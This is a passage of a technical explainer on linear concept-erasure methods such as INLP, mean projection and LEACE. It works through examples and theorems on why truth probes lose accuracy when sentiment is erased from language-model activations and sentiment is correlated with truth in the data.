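Kumar and colleagues prove that the first pass can remove the wrong direction even under favourable conditions. Suppose some entries of the activation carry only sentiment and separate the classes perfectly, while other entries carry only truth. If truth is correlated with sentiment among the sentences nearest the boundary, an SVM gives the truth entries some weight too, even though the sentiment entries are enough, because doing so widens the margin. The removed direction then tilts towards truth, so the projection removes some truth information and mixes the rest with sentiment. Later passes can't undo the mixing.

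Every projection shortens the activations, and enough projections reduce them to zero. Kumar and colleagues took a classifier that predicts whether one sentence contradicts another and removed information about the presence of negation words from its input activations. The classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance at every nonzero level of correlation between the contradiction and negation labels. They kept the classifier frozen, so the result probably overstates how much accuracy a retrained probe would lose.

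When the labels are balanced, a retrained classifier can keep almost all of its accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues removed information about the dialect group of a tweet's author from a sentiment classifier's hidden layer, then retrained the final layer. With both groups equally common among happy and sad tweets, sentiment accuracy fell from 76% to 75%. They used the refinement that trains each pass within one target class. Although this experiment tested sentiment after removing dialect, rather than truth after removing sentiment, it suggests that the total loss in the four-sentence example is far from typical.

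INLP may also miss the directions the model uses. Rozanova and colleagues studied models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and erased the correct answer from the vector that feeds the final classifier. In one RoBERTa model, a probe's accuracy for that answer fell from 78.1% to 40.6%, but the model's own accuracy fell by only 1.6 points, from 79.8%. In another, the model's accuracy fell by 16.5 points. Rozanova and colleagues attribute the weak effects to the small number of directions removed from a very large space. RoBERTa's final classifier also has a nonlinear layer, so it may use information that linear probes can't detect. If a probe can no longer find sentiment after INLP, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model has stopped using it.

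### One mean projection against 35 passes

A single projection is enough if it removes the right direction. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposes mean projection, which removes the difference between the two class averages, w = μ⁺ − μ⁻. In the four-sentence example, the pleasant sentences average (1, 2) and the grim ones (−1, −2), so w is (2, 4). After projection, both true sentences lie at (0.8, −0.4) and both false ones at (−0.8, 0.4). Each point now has one pleasant and one grim sentence, so no probe, linear or nonlinear, can predict sentiment. A refitted truth probe still classifies all four sentences correctly.

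Mean projection works because a linear probe relies on a direction along which the classes differ. Along any direction v, the difference between the two classes' average scores is v·(μ⁺ − μ⁻). Mean projection makes μ⁺ and μ⁻ equal, so this difference becomes zero for every v. LEACE, described in the next section, also makes the class means equal.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the gender experiments from the original INLP paper with both methods:

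| | One mean projection | INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier's accuracy for gender (chance is 50%) | 50.6% | 50.5%, after 14 passes |
| Changes among the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words | 8 of 120 | 43 of 120, after 35 passes |

Mean projection erased gender about as well as INLP and disturbed the rest of the space much less. After 35 INLP passes, the similarity between word vectors agreed better with human ratings of word similarity, with the correlation rising from 0.373 to 0.489. Most of this improvement came from having fewer dimensions, not from removing gender, because one mean projection followed by 34 random projections gave an average of 0.478, and 35 random projections alone gave 0.447. A change in truth accuracy after many INLP passes to remove sentiment could have the same cause, so it needs to be compared with the change after removing an equal number of random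 directions.

These results also show that INLP can take more passes than erasing a concept requires. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded from INLP that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. Many directions may well predict gender, but one projection was enough to stop linear classifiers from finding it. Similarly, removing the valence axis in Qwen3-4B may have failed to erase sentiment because the axis differed from the mean difference between positive and negative reviews, not because erasing sentiment requires many directions.

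Mean projection can also fail, because a few extreme activations can pull a class average away from most of its class. A classifier may then still separate many of the remaining sentences. Haghighatkhah and colleagues describe a version based on a multidimensional median that resists outliers, but computing that median exactly is impractical for long vectors.

A researcher might want to remove unrelated information from the mean difference. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) does something similar when it removes the main patterns of variation in neutral text from its emotion directions, though it notes that this may discard information about sentiment. A cleaned direction may describe emotion better, but it is less effective for erasing sentiment. Once it no longer matches the mean difference, projecting it out leaves a difference between the class averages that a new probe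 can use.

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) trains a projection that removes a fixed number of dimensions, chosen to make a classifier's best prediction of the label as bad as possible. For linear regression, the paper proves that the best single direction to remove is the covariance between the activations and the label. INLP's first direction is the vector of regression weights, which is generally different, so INLP may remove more dimensions than necessary. In the four-sentence example, with pleasant coded as 1 and grim as −1, the covariance points along (1, 2), like the mean difference, and the regression weights are (1, 0), the same as the SVM's.

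For classifiers such as logistic regression, there is no exact formula for the projection, so R-LACE alternates between improving the classifier and improving the projection. It can find a very small set of directions to remove, but the researcher has to choose how many and run an optimisation that mean projection does not need.

### When to use INLP

INLP is still the right tool when a researcher wants a list of orthogonal directions that predict sentiment, because mean projection gives only one direction for two classes. The held-out accuracy of each INLP classifier also shows how much sentiment a probe can still find after the most useful directions are removed. A stratified version of INLP can do the same for truth.

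The list of removed directions can also show whether INLP removed information about truth or morality along with sentiment. Rozanova and colleagues keep only the directions that INLP found and discard the rest, a method they call mnestic probing. They found this more informative than erasure when a label has few classes and the activations have many dimensions. To apply it to sentiment, one would train a truth probe on the removed directions alone. If the probe does well on a crossed dataset, those directions carry truth as well as sentiment, so a fall in truth accuracy after erasure is hard to attribute to the loss of sentiment alone.

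The directions on the list are not necessarily separate kinds of sentiment. INLP makes them orthogonal regardless of how the model represents sentiment, and a different classifier or penalty can produce a different list. The list should exclude directions found after held-out accuracy has fallen to the majority-class rate.

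## Removing sentiment in one step with LEACE

INLP needs many passes because each pass removes only the direction that one classifier used. LEACE instead makes a single affine edit, which multiplies each activation by a matrix and adds a constant. No linear probe can learn sentiment from the edited activations of the sentences used to fit LEACE. Of all affine edits with that property, LEACE changes the activations the least.

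### When linear probes can't find sentiment

The method rests on a theorem in *LEACE*, which proves that three conditions always hold or fail together:

1. The activations are linearly guarded, meaning that no linear probe predicts sentiment better than a constant guess under any convex loss.
2. Pleasant and grim sentences have the same average activation.
3. Every entry of the activation has zero covariance with the sentiment label.

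A loss is the penalty that training assigns to a probe's score. It is convex if the penalty for an average of scores is never larger than the average of their penalties. The usual losses for logistic regression, SVMs and least squares are convex.

The second and third conditions are equivalent by simple algebra, which EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE*, a blog post from the research group behind the method, sets out. Let Z be 1 for pleasant sentences and 0 for grim ones, let p be the share of pleasant sentences, and let μ be the average of all the activations. Then

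Cov(X, Z) = E[XZ] − E[X]E[Z] = p(μ⁺ − μ) = p(1 − p)(μ⁺ − μ⁻).

The covariance is therefore the mean difference multiplied by a constant, and one is zero exactly when the other is.

Equal averages defeat every linear probe because of Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Take a probe with score w·x + b and a convex loss L. Within the class labelled z, whose average activation is μ_z,

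E[L(w·X + b, z) | Z = z] ≥ L(w·μ_z + b, z).

If both classes have the same average, μ, the right-hand side is the loss from giving every sentence the same score, w·μ + b. The probe therefore does no better than that constant score.

For the converse, suppose the averages differ. A logistic regression that makes the best constant guess has all weights at zero and predicts a probability of p. At that point, the gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights is −Cov(X, Z), which isn't zero because the averages differ. A small step of the weights in the direction of Cov(X, Z) therefore gives a probe with a lower loss than any constant guess.

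The theorem does not cover accuracy, because accuracy isn't a convex loss. Suppose each activation is a single number, with pleasant sentences at −1, −1, −1 and 3, and grim ones at 1, 1, 1 and −3. Both classes average zero, yet the rule "negative numbers are pleasant" classifies six of the eight correctly. Logistic regression won't find this rule, since a constant guess already minimises its loss, but a direct search for the most accurate threshold could. The theorem also doesn't cover nonlinear probes, which need a separate test.

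### The smallest edit that works

Mean projection already makes the class averages equal, and so do many other edits. LEACE is the affine edit that does this with the smallest average squared change, E‖x′ − x‖². It needs the average activation μ, the covariance matrix Σ of the activations, and the vector s of covariances between the activations and sentiment. The edit has three steps:

1. Whiten. Subtract μ and multiply by W = Σ^(−1/2). The new entries are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Their covariance with sentiment is Ws.
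2. Project. Remove the component along Ws.
3. Unwhiten. Multiply by Σ^(1/2) and add μ back.

For a single sentiment label, the three steps combine into

x′ = μ + P(x − μ), with P = I − s sᵀ Σ⁻¹ / (sᵀ Σ⁻¹ s).

The covariance of the edited activations with sentiment is Ps = s − s = 0, so the theorem applies.

This is the smallest edit that erases sentiment. If the matrix D = P − I represents the change, erasing sentiment requires Ds = −s. The average squared change equals the sum of the squared entries of M = DΣ^(1/2), and the requirement becomes M(Ws) = −s. Any part of M that acts on directions orthogonal to Ws adds to the sum without helping to meet the requirement, so the smallest M acts only along Ws, as the projection in the second step does.

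The formula combines two directions from the previous section. Up to scale, sᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) is the sentiment that a least-squares regression would predict from the activation. This prediction determines how much LEACE subtracts along s, which is parallel to the mean difference. Mean projection uses the mean difference to set both the amount and the direction of the subtraction.

### Two worked examples

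Suppose activations have two numbers and an average of zero, with

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and s = (1, 0).

If pleasant sentences are coded 1 and grim ones −1, in equal numbers, this value of s means that the pleasant sentences average (1, 0) and the grim ones (−1, 0). The inverse of Σ is [[2/3, −1/3], [−1/3, 2/3]], so sᵀΣ⁻¹ = (2/3, −1/3) and sᵀΣ⁻¹s = 2/3. The projection matrix is

P = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] − [[1, −1/2], [0, 0]] = [[0, 1/2], [0, 1]],

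which maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₂/2, x₂). The average squared change is E(x₁ − x₂/2)² = 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Setting x₁ to zero would also erase sentiment, but the average squared change would be 2.

The value x₂/2 is the best linear guess of x₁ from x₂, because their covariance is 1 and the variance of x₂ is 2. LEACE replaces the erased coordinate with this guess instead of setting it to zero. A linear probe still can't recover sentiment from the guess, because x₂ has the same average in both classes. In activations with more dimensions, LEACE likewise replaces the component along s with its best linear guess from the components orthogonal to s. Activations can therefore still vary along the sentiment direction after a successful erasure.

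The four-sentence dataset used earlier to illustrate INLP gives a second comparison:

| Sentence | Original | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, pleasant | (1, 0) | (0.8, −0.4) | (0, −2) |
| False, pleasant | (1, 4) | (−0.8, 0.4) | (0, 2) |
| False, grim | (−1, 0) | (−0.8, 0.4) | (0, 2) |
| True, grim | (−1, −4) | (0.8, −0.4) | (0, −2) |

Here Σ = [[1, 2], [2, 8]] and s = (1, 2), so LEACE maps (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂ − 2x₁). The average squared change is 5, compared with 8.2 for mean projection. LEACE also keeps the averages of the true and false sentences at their original distance of 4, while mean projection reduces it to 1.8.

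A refitted truth probe is nonetheless perfect after either edit. More generally, a refitted linear probe without regularisation is equally accurate after LEACE and mean projection, provided both use the same estimate of s. This is because both edits destroy exactly one direction, s, and a linear map can convert either set of edited activations into the other. LEACE's smaller edit does matter for regularised probes, which penalise the large weights needed to read a shrunken signal. It also matters for frozen probes, and for the model itself if the edited activations go back into it.

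The contrast with INLP is larger because INLP removes many more dimensions. When *LEACE* compared the methods on part-of-speech tags in BERT, INLP removed 360 dimensions and LEACE removed 17.

### Steering as a special case

Researchers also remove concepts by steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs. The standard steering method for erasing a concept is mean projection. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that mean projection is a special case of LEACE. The two edits are identical when the activations have a mean of zero and an identity covariance matrix, so that whitening leaves them unchanged.

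Real activations generally meet neither condition. If the average isn't zero, steering also shifts all the activations together, which can leave a frozen probe's threshold in the wrong place. If the entries are correlated, steering usually changes the activations more than necessary.

The extra change can damage unrelated content. Gaintseva and colleagues tried to switch Llama-2-7B-chat from toxicity to helpfulness, using edits that reverse the concept rather than only erase it. A judge model scored how well the output preserved four unrelated concepts. At the highest strength, ordinary steering lowered this score from 8.46 to 3.11, while the score was 8.47 with the switching method derived from LEACE. Those edits were five times as strong as erasure, so erasure would probably produce a smaller difference.

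Gaintseva and colleagues also add a strength setting β, which replaces P with

P_β = I − β s sᵀ Σ⁻¹ / (sᵀ Σ⁻¹ s).

Setting β to 1 gives full erasure, and a value between 0 and 1 leaves a share 1 − β of the covariance. If a probe is refitted without regularisation, its truth accuracy can change only at β = 1. For every β below 1 the matrix is invertible, so the probe can undo the edit and reach its original accuracy. Plotting truth accuracy as β rises gradually is informative only for a frozen probe or for the model's own output.

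### Neutral sentences and numerical ratings

With more than two classes, the label has one column per class, each containing 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. The vector s becomes a matrix Σ_XZ with the same number of columns, and the general formula is

P = I − W⁺(WΣ_XZ)(WΣ_XZ)⁺W,

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, a version of the inverse that exists for every matrix. The columns of Σ_XZ sum to zero, so erasing k classes removes at most k − 1 dimensions. The 17 dimensions in the BERT experiment correspond to 18 part-of-speech tags.

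What LEACE removes depends on how neutral sentences are labeled. Suppose the average activations are (1, 0) for pleasant sentences, (0, 1) for neutral ones and (−1, 0) for grim ones, with equal numbers of each. If sentiment is a single score of 1, 0 or −1, its covariance with the activations is (2/3, 0). LEACE then removes only the first direction, and a probe can still use the second coordinate to tell neutral sentences from emotional ones. If the three groups are labeled as separate classes, LEACE removes both directions. The choice of labels matters for any moral dataset that includes neutral actions, because a probe could otherwise use emotional intensity as a shortcut.

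Ratings, such as a scale from 1 to 7, have a similar weakness. Zero covariance guarantees only that no linear probe predicts the rating better than a constant under squared loss. A classifier that separates ratings above 4 from the rest may still work, because the two groups can have different average activations. One fix is to erase the rating and the above-or-below-4 category together, as separate columns of the label.

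Erasing a multi-class confounder can make the wanted information easier to find. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used LEACE to remove information about language or source from document embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole texts. In one multilingual search task, the share of searches that ranked the matching document first rose from 0.18 to 0.83. Scores on unrelated benchmarks didn't fall, so the embeddings seem to have kept most of their other content. The search compared whole vectors, so differences in language could outweigh similarity in content. A trained truth probe can already give sentiment little weight, so removing sentiment could in principle raise its accuracy too, but there is less room for improvement.

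Fan and colleagues also point out that LEACE alters the content we want to keep when that content is related to the erased label. Some variants of LEACE try to protect this content, so they are relevant to the problem of correlated labels.

### Using each sentence's own label

Ordinary LEACE applies one fixed function to every activation, whatever its label. If the label of each sentence is known, an even smaller edit is possible, called oracle LEACE:

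x′ = x + (p − z)(μ⁺ − μ⁻),

where z is 1 for a pleasant sentence and 0 for a grim one. With equal classes, it subtracts half the mean difference from each pleasant activation and adds half to each grim one. In the first worked example, every activation moves by exactly one unit, so the average squared change is 1, compared with 1.5 for LEACE.

The ratio between the mean squared changes the two edits make to the activations is the share of sentiment's variance that a linear regression can predict from the activations, here two-thirds. When the regression predicts sentiment perfectly, as in the four-sentence dataset, the two edits are identical.

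Because oracle LEACE uses the label to edit the activation, it can leave a trace of the label behind. Suppose each activation is a single number, equal to 1 for three-quarters of the pleasant sentences and one-quarter of the grim ones, and 0 otherwise. Before the edit, the best possible classifier is right 75% of the time. The class means differ by 0.5, so oracle LEACE moves the pleasant sentences to 0.75 and −0.25 and the grim ones to 1.25 and 0.25. Both classes now average 0.5, and linear probes trained in the usual way learn nothing about sentiment. But no pleasant sentence shares a value with a grim one, so a nonlinear probe can identify sentiment every time.

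EleutherAI observed this in preliminary experiments, where neural networks trained from scratch on the edited data often learned the concept more easily than networks trained on the original data. LEACE can't have this effect, because a fixed function of the activation can't add information about the label. It also works on sentences without sentiment labels, so it is the better default for the sentiment test.

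### How well the erasure carries over to new sentences

LEACE makes the class averages equal, up to rounding error, on the sentences used to fit it. The averages will still differ on new sentences because s is only an estimate. In the earlier calculation, a sentiment direction estimated from 4,000 sentences had a cosine of 0.90 with the true one. Removing it would shrink the difference between the class averages only from 3σ to about 1.3σ. If the activations are normally distributed, the best linear classifier's accuracy would fall from 93% to 74%. With a direction estimated from 100 sentences, about 95% of the original difference would remain.

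A check can miss remaining sentiment if the new sentiment probe trains on the same sentences as the eraser. The two classes have equal averages on those sentences after erasure, so the probe can learn only a constant. It will then score at chance on held-out text, however much sentiment that text still contains. The probe has to train on sentences that the eraser has not used.

This affects how to interpret one otherwise careful use of LEACE. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) studied AION-1, a model that estimates galaxies' distances from images and brightness measurements. They used LEACE to erase spatial extent, which is how spread out a galaxy's light is. On held-out galaxies, the probe's R² was 0.903 before erasure and zero when the probe was refitted afterward. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means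 predictions no better than the average. An eraser fitted to shuffled labels left R² at 0.902, so removing an arbitrary direction doesn't explain the fall. But the eraser and the refitted probe used the same training galaxies, so the refitted probe would have scored about zero in any case. Still, with 54,204 galaxies and only 768 entries per activation, a probe trained on different galaxies would probably have found little spatial extent left.

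Errors in Σ do less harm than errors in s. Ps remains zero if any other matrix replaces Σ⁻¹ in the one-label formula, provided the denominator is not zero. A poor estimate of Σ therefore makes the edit larger than necessary but does not weaken the erasure, so it is safe to regularise Σ. Regularising is essential when there are fewer sentences than entries, because Σ then has no inverse. Zhang and colleagues added 0.1% of the average variance to its diagonal. Adding a very large amount would turn LEACE into mean projection.

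Estimating Σ also doesn't require sentiment labels. Gaintseva and colleagues used 50,000 examples for Σ and 1,000 for the covariances with each concept. A researcher with a few thousand labelled sentences could likewise estimate Σ from a larger set of unlabelled text, as long as that text resembles the labelled sentences.

### Erasing sentiment from different layers of BERT

Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, used LEACE to erase sentiment from each of the 12 layers of BERT-base, with labels from a standard set of film-review sentences. Billa measured how much the erasure reduced the distance between the activations of minimal pairs, which are texts that differ mainly in sentiment. The control was a random erasure that changed the activations by the same amount.

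| | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance removed by erasing sentiment | 2.6% | 3.2% | 7.2% | 6.8% |
| Distance removed by random erasure | −0.3% | −0.7% | −0.1% | 0.1% |

The sentiment direction accounts for more of the distance in later layers than in earlier ones, and random edits have almost no effect at any layer. But even at layer 9, about 93% of the distance remains. Du and colleagues found much the same when they removed a shared sentiment direction in newer models.

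As in that study, a large remaining distance doesn't show that a probe can still find sentiment. Billa treats the experiment only as supporting evidence, and 3 of its 11 checks for unintended effects failed. The same study erased negation and measured how well BERT could judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy fell from 59% to 45.7% at layer 6 but improved at some other layers, so a result from one layer doesn't reliably predict the effect of the same erasure at another.

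### Erased information can return in the next layer

The guarantee applies only to the activations that LEACE edits. If the model continues running on those activations, later layers can make the erased label linearly readable again. In the astronomy model, Zhang and colleagues erased spatial extent from the output of the first of 12 blocks and let the rest of the model run. After the attention step of the second block, a new probe for spatial extent had an R² of 0.909, compared with 0.912 in the unedited model.

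One likely reason is that they fitted the eraser to the average over all 585 tokens of a galaxy. Applying it to every token guarantees that the average has no linear information about spatial extent, but individual tokens may still carry some. Attention combines tokens in unequal proportions, which could bring that information back into the average. The next layer could also let a linear probe read information that only a nonlinear probe could read before. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, or show whether the model rebuilt the original representation or formed another one.

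The erasure still had a lasting effect on how well a probe could read redshift, the measure of distance that the model predicts. The probe's R² fell by 0.105 at the edited layer and by 0.054 at the end of the model, where the eraser fitted to shuffled labels lowered it by only 0.011. Spatial extent had become almost fully readable again, but its new form didn't completely replace what the edit had removed.

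The same thing could easily happen with sentiment. If a researcher edits only the activation at the full stop of "Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year.", attention in the next layer can copy sentiment from the unedited words "kills" and "Malaria", so sentiment would probably be available again to a truth probe trained five layers later. The five-step test avoids this if the researcher edits stored activations from one layer and trains the truth probe directly on them, because the model does no further computation between the edit and the probe.

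### Erasing sentiment at every layer

A different question is whether a model can still work out truth when sentiment is missing throughout its computation. That requires an edit at every layer, which *LEACE* calls concept scrubbing. Fitting all the erasers on the unedited model and switching them on together may not work, because an edit at layer 1 changes the activations that reach layer 2, and the eraser for layer 2 no longer matches them. The procedure therefore goes through the model in order:

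1. Run the labelled sentences up to the first layer, fit LEACE to its input and apply the edit.
2. Pass the edited activations through that layer.
3. Fit a new eraser to the result, apply it, and continue to the last layer.

INLP is poorly suited to removing sentiment across dozens of layers because the dimensions it removes would add up quickly. LEACE removes only one dimension per layer for a two-class sentiment label.

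The total effect on the model can still be large. When *LEACE* scrubbed part-of-speech information from LLaMA and Pythia models, their error in predicting text more than doubled, while removing random subspaces of the same size had a far smaller effect. Grammar probably matters more than sentiment for predicting most text, so scrubbing sentiment may do less damage. But if truth accuracy fell after scrubbing, the model might have understood the sentences less well. A researcher would need to measure its general language performance and repeat the procedure with random directions before attributing the fall to a link between sentiment and truth.

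## Why accuracy falls when sentiment and the target are correlated in the data

A truth probe can lose most of its accuracy after sentiment erasure even if the model stores truth and sentiment completely separately. This happens when most true sentences in the dataset are pleasant and most false ones are unpleasant, because the eraser then removes part of the truth signal along with sentiment.

### A model with separate coordinates for truth and sentiment

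Let W be 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, and let Z be 1 for pleasant sentences and −1 for grim ones. Half of the sentences are true, half are pleasant, and the two labels have a correlation of 0.8, so they agree on 90% of the sentences. Each activation has two numbers:

x₁ = W + noise and x₂ = Z + noise,

where the two noise terms are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. A probe that answers "true" whenever x₁ is positive has an accuracy of Φ(1/0.5) = Φ(2) = 97.7%, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. A probe fitted to both coordinates would do slightly better, at about 98.5%, because a pleasant sentence in this dataset is more likely to be true.

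LEACE removes the direction in which activations covary with sentiment. The second coordinate, x₂, has a covariance of 1 with Z. The first, x₁, has a covariance of 0.8 with Z, only because W is correlated with Z. LEACE therefore removes the direction (0.8, 1). This leaves only x₁ − 0.8x₂, the combination that doesn't change along that direction. Its noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(1 + 0.8²) = 0.64.

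| Sentences | Share | Average activation | Average of x₁ − 0.8x₂ | Accuracy of refitted truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, pleasant | 45% | (1, 1) | 0.2 | 62% |
| False, grim | 45% | (−1, −1) | −0.2 | 62% |
| True, grim | 5% | (1, −1) | 1.8 | 99.8% |
| False, pleasant | 5% | (−1, 1) | −1.8 | 99.8% |

The overall accuracy is 0.9 × 62.3% + 0.1 × 99.8% = 66%. Mean projection gives the same figure because it removes the same direction. INLP would do worse because its first pass removes a different direction and leaves some sentiment behind, so a second pass removes everything.

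If we fit LEACE on a crossed dataset instead, x₁ has no covariance with sentiment, so LEACE removes only x₂ and the truth probe's accuracy stays at 97.7%. The model is the same in both cases, so the drop in accuracy to 66% comes entirely from the mix of sentences in the data.

Weaker correlations do less damage, but the loss grows quickly:

| Correlation between truth and sentiment | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
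|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth accuracy after LEACE | 97.7% | 96.1% | 90.6% | 80.2% | 66.0% | 50.0% |

Moral datasets probably fall in the right half of this table. In this example, the correlations of 0.57 and 0.67 that Cho and colleagues were left with would reduce accuracy to 82% and 76%. The comparison is rough because their figures come from ratings instead of binary labels, and the accuracy loss depends on the noise. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, a correlation of 0.8 would leave accuracy at 95%. Still, a fall of 15 or 20 points on such data would be weak evidence that a model represents morality and valence together.

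Kumar and colleagues produced the same kind of false positive with INLP on real text. They trained each classifier on examples that all had the same value of the concept they would later erase, so it had no reason to use that concept. One classifier predicted the sentiment of tweets, and the erased concept was the race of the tweet's author. Whenever the two labels were correlated in the data used for erasure, the frozen classifier's accuracy eventually fell below 60%. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on race.

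### Sentiment remains within each class

The eraser fitted on correlated data also leaves a lot of sentiment behind. Among true sentences, x₁ − 0.8x₂ averages 0.2 for pleasant ones and 1.8 for grim ones, a gap of 2.5 standard deviations. A randomly chosen grim true sentence has a higher value than a randomly chosen pleasant one 96% of the time. The same holds for false sentences.

The usual check, which is to train a new linear sentiment probe after the erasure, does not detect this. Over the whole dataset, pleasant sentences average 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × (−1.8) = 0, and grim sentences also average zero, so the new probe learns nothing and the erasure looks complete.

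The refitted truth probe is therefore still sensitive to sentiment, and is now more likely to label grim sentences true. With the same eraser, the same probe would score 81% instead of 66% on a crossed test set, where the four combinations of truth and sentiment are equally common. Reporting accuracy separately for each combination would reveal the problem.

### Why a better eraser can't solve the problem

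*LEACE* shows that linear guardedness is equivalent to statistical parity, as well as to equal averages and zero covariance. Statistical parity means that every linear classifier has the same average output for each class of the erased label. In the example, 90% of pleasant sentences are true, compared with 10% of grim ones. A probe that tracks only truth must therefore score pleasant sentences higher on average, which linear guardedness rules out.

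He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, turn this into a theorem. They measure the association between the labels by

β = P(true | pleasant) − P(true | grim),

which is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the example. Suppose β isn't zero and the activations are linearly guarded against sentiment over the whole dataset. Then no linear score can have both of these properties:

- its average differs between true and false sentences;
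- among sentences with the same truth label, its average doesn't depend on sentiment.

To prove this, take a score with the second property, and let its average be g₁ for true sentences and g₀ for false ones. Its average over pleasant sentences is g₀ + P(true | pleasant)(g₁ − g₀). The average over grim sentences is the same, but with P(true | grim) in place of P(true | pleasant). The difference between the two averages is β(g₁ − g₀). Guardedness requires this difference to be zero, and β isn't zero, so g₁ = g₀ and the score lacks the first property.

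An eraser therefore cannot achieve both global guardedness (over the whole dataset) and within-class guardedness (among true sentences and among false sentences separately) unless it removes all linear information about truth. LEACE keeps some of that information in the example, so it has to leave some linear information about sentiment within the classes.

The theorem also fixes how much sentiment stays. Let q be the share of true sentences, let γ = P(pleasant | true) − P(pleasant | false), and let μ′₁ and μ′₀ be the average edited activations of true and false sentences. If we code pleasant as 1 and grim as 0, then after global erasure

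average within-class covariance with sentiment = −q(1 − q) γ (μ′₁ − μ′₀).

In the example, x₁ − 0.8x₂ averages 0.36 for true sentences and −0.36 for false ones, so its covariance with sentiment within each class is −0.25 × 0.8 × 0.72 = −0.144. Because this covariance is negative, grim sentences now score higher within each class. The more linear truth signal an eraser keeps, the more within-class sentiment it must also keep to cancel the correlation between that signal and sentiment.

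The conflict remains under stronger erasure. He and colleagues prove a second version for activations fully independent of sentiment, where even a nonlinear probe can't detect it. No score computed from such activations can both carry information about truth and be independent of sentiment within each class.

When β is zero, the two kinds of guardedness are compatible, but LEACE guarantees only the global kind. Suppose that in a crossed dataset, pleasantness shifts the activations of true sentences along (1, 1) and those of false sentences along (1, −1). LEACE removes the average shift, (1, 0). Sentiment can still be predicted from the second coordinate once the truth label is known, because pleasant sentences have higher values than unpleasant ones among true sentences and lower values among false ones. Researchers using a crossed dataset should therefore also check for remaining sentiment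 information within each truth class.

### Imputation and conditional leakage

If a probe can still predict sentiment after erasure, there are two possible sources. The first is imputation, which is He and colleagues' term for inferring sentiment from the truth label. In the example, anyone who knows that a sentence is true can guess that it is pleasant and be right 90% of the time, without seeing the activation. The second is conditional leakage, which is any information about sentiment that the activation still contains among sentences with the same truth label.

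Imputation alone has a limit. The best AUROC that the truth label can give for predicting sentiment is

1/2 + |β|/2,

or 0.9 in the example. If a sentiment probe scores above this ceiling on the erased activations, they must contain conditional leakage.

An AUROC below the ceiling doesn't prove that no sentiment information remains. After the first eraser, x₁ − 0.8x₂ predicts sentiment over the whole dataset with an AUROC of only 0.55, far below the ceiling of 0.9. Within each truth class, however, its AUROC is 0.96 if we count higher values as grim. The overall AUROC depends little on pairs that share a truth label, because most pairs of one pleasant and one grim sentence also differ in truth. He and colleagues recommend reporting the AUROC within each class as well as the ceiling.

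Imputation can also make a successful erasure look like a failure. If we fit the eraser on crossed data and then test for sentiment on the correlated dataset, x₁ alone predicts sentiment with 88% accuracy, even though it contains no sentiment, because it reveals truth. Kumar and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a network to judge contradictions while hiding the presence of negation words from a probe. The probe's accuracy levelled off above 50%, at a value that rose with the correlation between the two labels. They note that a perfect erasure would also produce this level, but that reaching it doesn't prove the erasure was perfect.

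### Predicting the loss before erasing anything

A researcher can estimate how much of a fall to expect from the labels alone. The estimate uses AUROC, which compares pairs of one true and one false sentence. In the example, these pairs divide as follows:

- 81% compare a pleasant true sentence with a grim false one;
- 1% compare a grim true sentence with a pleasant false one;
- 18% compare two sentences with the same sentiment.

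Let Δ be the distance, in standard deviations, between the average scores of true and false sentences with the same sentiment. He and colleagues assume that scores are normally distributed with the same spread in all four groups. If Δ is the same for pleasant and grim sentences, the AUROC after erasure is Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2) for the first kind of pair and Φ((1 + β)Δ/√2) for the second. For pairs with the same sentiment, it stays at Φ(Δ/√2).

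Before erasure, a probe that uses x₁ has Δ = 2/0.5 = 4 and an AUROC of 0.998 for every kind of pair. The formula predicts that erasure will lower the AUROC to Φ(0.8/√2) = 0.71 for the large first group and to 0.77 on average over all pairs. The actual average is 0.73, because the eraser also mixes noise from x₂ into what remains of x₁, and the formula doesn't include that noise.

In a sentiment test, this prediction would serve as a baseline. If truth AUROC falls by about the predicted amount, the correlated labels are enough to explain the fall. A much larger fall needs another explanation, especially if it appears among pairs with the same sentiment, where the correlation has less effect.

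He and colleagues tested the prediction on images instead of text. They took activations of face photographs from four image models and chose 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones. In each pair, one attribute was the target and they erased the other with LEACE. From measurements made before erasure, the formula predicted the loss in AUROC from pairs of photographs that differed in the erased attribute. Its average error was about 0.003, and it explained 92% to 96% of the variation across attribute pairs. However, most of the associations between attributes were weak, and the losses averaged only 0.011 to 0.014.

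A second test used 19,237 chest X-rays, with a much stronger association between the labels. The target was a collapsed lung, and the erased label was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without, so β was about 0.77, close to the 0.8 in the worked example. The correlation between the labels was lower, at about 0.54, because far fewer images showed a tube than a collapsed lung. The results below are for a model trained on chest X-rays:

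| AUROC | Before erasure | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 |
| Collapsed lung, neural-network probe | 0.918 | 0.897 |
| Chest tube, best probe, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 |
| Chest tube, best probe, within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 |

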